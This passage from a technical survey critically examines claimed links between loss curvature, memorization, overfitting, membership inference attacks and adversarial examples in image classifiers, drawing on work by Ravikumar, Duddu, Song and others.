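The offset c makes this bound much weaker than it looks. A memorization score cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if c is below 1. One term of c is (4n − 1)γ/L, where n is the number of training records and γ comes from an assumed limit on the generalization gap. With 50,000 records and L = 1, γ would have to be below 0.000005. If γ were 0.05, this term alone would be about 10,000. Another term averages the cube of the distance to the neighbour, and the rare records of most interest are the least likely to have a close neighbour. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that this term is zero for a centred Gaussian, but the average cube of a length is positive unless the neighbour is identical.

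Their experiments support the link better than the theorem does. They used 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 100 trained on ImageNet, sorted the training images into 50 bins by memorization score, and took the highest curvature in each bin. The relationship was roughly linear, except at the extremes. However, they fitted the slope and offset to the data, so the test does not check the size of the bound. The curvature estimate they plotted is also proportional to the trace of the squared Hessian, whereas the theorem uses the trace of the Hessian itself, so a linear relationship with the first does not imply one with the second.

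A second theorem limits average curvature under differential privacy by

L(n + 1)(1 − e^(−κ)) + c₂

where κ is the privacy budget and c₂ another offset that grows with n. Ravikumar and colleagues trained private networks with budgets from 5 to 100 and obtained a close fit. But over that range, 1 − e^(−κ) rises only from 0.993 to 1. The shape of the fitted curve must therefore come almost entirely from the loss limit L, which they modelled separately as a function of κ with three free constants.

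The paper's third theorem is simple and sound. Under differential privacy with τ = 0, the probability that a model labels a record correctly when trained without it is at least e^(−κ) times the probability when trained with it. The memorization score is therefore at most 1 − e^(−κ), which is 0.095 for κ = 0.1 and 0.86 for κ = 2. The theorem does not involve curvature, so it does not connect memorization to input sensitivity.

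Curvature can also serve as a membership signal. In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy (2024) found that the curvature of the loss is higher on average for test images than for training images. Their explanation is that training places members in flatter parts of the loss surface. Their attack estimates the curvature from the model's outputs alone and compares it with the curvature for shadow models trained with and without the record. They report that the attack outperformed earlier ones on CIFAR-100 models trained on about 5,000 images or more.

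The paper also gives a theorem that curvature reveals more than confidence once the training set is large enough, assuming that its upper bounds on both signals are tight. Its limit on how far apart the outputs with and without a record can be is κ. Under differential privacy, that limit also applies to anything an attacker computes from the model, including curvature. Above the stated training-set size, the curvature bound exceeds κ, so it cannot be tight. The evidence that the attack works therefore has to come from the experiments.

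Low curvature at a record does not mean the record is safe from adversarial examples, because curvature, like the gradient norm, partly measures confidence. In the two-input model used earlier, the curvature at (1, 0.5) is 0.75. Multiplying both weights by ten does not move the decision boundary, so the record is still 0.67 from it, but confidence rises so much that the curvature drops to 0.00015.

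The effect of adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with a simple link between the two attacks. Ravikumar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it lowers input-loss curvature, but Li and colleagues found that it generally raised memorization scores. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because its offset can grow while curvature falls. Curvature is therefore more useful for ranking records under one training method than for comparing methods.

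A measure that tracks memorization on average can also fail to rank individual records. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss curvature of image generators during training. Average curvature on training images rose together with the share of generated images that copied training data. When copying accelerated, curvature on training images began to diverge from curvature on held-out images, while the held-out loss kept falling and did not reveal the copying. But an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it, so the paper introduced a separate score for individual images, based on how much including an image in training raises the model's probability of generating it.

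### Predicting how defences affect other risks

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) give the broadest version of the overfitting account in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*. They conjecture that overfitting and memorization explain why a defence against one risk often changes a model's exposure to another. For each defence and each risk, their framework lists factors that rise or fall with it. A developer finds the factors that a defence and a risk share, then predicts that the defence will increase the risk if a factor moves in the same direction for both, and decrease it if the directions differ.

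The table applies this method to adversarial training and membership inference. A plus sign means the defence or risk is associated with more of the factor, and a minus sign means it is associated with less.

| Factor | Adversarial training | Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Predicted effect of the defence on membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | + | | − | Decrease |
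| Length of the tail of rare classes | − | + | + | Decrease |
| Reliance on stable features | + | | − | Decrease |
| Smoothness of the loss | + | − | | |
| Difference in outputs between members and non-members | + | | + | Increase |
| Distance of training records from the boundary | + | − | − | Decrease |
| Model capacity | + | | + | Increase |

Four of the six shared factors predict a decrease, but most experiments have found an increase. Under the framework, developers resolve such conflicts by using expert knowledge to choose a dominant factor. Duddu and colleagues give priority to factors that attacks exploit directly, and say that most inference attacks rely on differences in outputs. This choice correctly predicts an increase, but the evidence that adversarial training widens those differences comes from Song and colleagues, who measured them with membership attacks, so the prediction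 relies on the result it is supposed to explain.

Some of the signs also describe what a defence needs, not what it does. For example, adversarial training works better with more data and larger networks but supplies neither. The sign for distance is also ambiguous. Records far from the boundary tend to be easy ones that the model has not memorized, so they leak little. But training on a record tends to move the boundary away from it, and boundary attacks rely on this.

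The table offers limited support for a common cause. A long tail and a short distance to the decision boundary each raise the risk of both adversarial examples and membership inference, which suggests that rare records near the boundary may be more vulnerable to both attacks. But Duddu and colleagues name training-set size and model capacity as the factors behind overfitting, and the table doesn't mark either as raising or lowering the risk of adversarial examples. Their table therefore links adversarial examples to memorization but not to the two main drivers of overfitting.

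Small synthetic datasets can illustrate the difference between overfitting and memorization by showing one without the other. In these examples, noise is added to only the training data or only the test data, so the two no longer come from the same distribution. This is why the near-equality between average memorization and the generalization gap does not hold in them.

Duddu and colleagues tested two new predictions on census data, but neither concerned adversarial examples or membership inference. The first was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. With ten attributes per person, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but with 20 or 30 attributes it barely changed. The second was that publishing explanations of a model's predictions would help an attacker infer the share of women in the training data.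 Attackers who used the explanations did guess better than chance, but they were not compared with attackers who saw only the predictions. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies correlations, not causes, and that other causes may exist.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) provides a software library for testing such interactions directly. One experiment tested how adversarial training affects attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden attribute such as race. The framework's shared factors suggested that the attack would become less successful, but Duddu and colleagues had expected the outcome to depend on how differently the model treated each group. On census data, the attack's accuracy rose by about two percentage points for both race and sex. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one training budget but was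 68% at a larger one, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. Waheed and colleagues found no consistent effect and concluded that developers need to measure interactions for each dataset and model.

### Adversarial examples in models that generalize well

The main objection to the overfitting account is that models with small generalization gaps still have adversarial examples. In baseline tests, Waheed and colleagues ran both attacks on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Four networks reached about 91% accuracy on test images in a two-label task. Projected gradient descent reversed most of their predictions, reducing accuracy to 9% to 10%. Yet a well-trained CelebA model was not susceptible to the likelihood-ratio attack. To obtain a susceptible model, they deliberately overfitted one until its accuracy was 94% on training images and 77% on test images. Even then, the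 attack found only 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

A defender of the overfitting account could reply that ordinary accuracy is the wrong measure, because Song and colleagues found that a model's robustness can generalize much worse than its accuracy. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* formalizes this as the robust generalization gap, the difference in worst-case loss between fresh and training records. Suppose an attacker guesses "member" whenever a search finds no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. If the search never misses one that exists, the attacker's membership advantage equals this gap.

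A membership inference attack that measured an input's distance to the decision boundary reached an advantage of about 0.8 on many adversarially trained face-recognition models, using only one shadow model. The face-recognition models were trained on small samples from a set of 1,560 photographs. On CIFAR-100, testing whether a prediction was robust was no better for inferring membership than testing whether it was correct, and sometimes worse, because the networks were not robust even on their training images.

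The robust gap also shows how much of a model's vulnerability overfitting can explain, because

robust error on fresh inputs = robust error on training records + robust generalization gap

The maker of adversarial examples benefits from all of the robust error on test images, while this membership attacker benefits only from the gap between test and training error. On CIFAR-10, the model that Song and colleagues trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method had a robust error of 53.4% on test images and 3.9% on training images, a gap of 49.5 points. Their ordinary model had a robust error of 100% on both, so its gap was zero. By this measure, overfitting accounts for most of the vulnerability that remained after adversarial training, but for none of the ordinary model's vulnerability.

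Memorization does not fill this gap, because adversarial examples can occur without it. The hypothetical steep classifier described earlier has no training records to memorize, yet every natural record has an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues also found adversarial examples on their spheres, where the labels contained no noise to memorize. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests that many adversarial examples come instead from features that are predictive but easy to alter, since a network trained on the changes that fooled another network learned to recognize natural images. Features that work throughout the training distribution need not produce a generalization gap, even if an attacker can easily alter them. A hospital could therefore collect enough records to make it hard to tell which patients' data were used in training, and still have a classifier that fails when someone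 slightly alters a scan.
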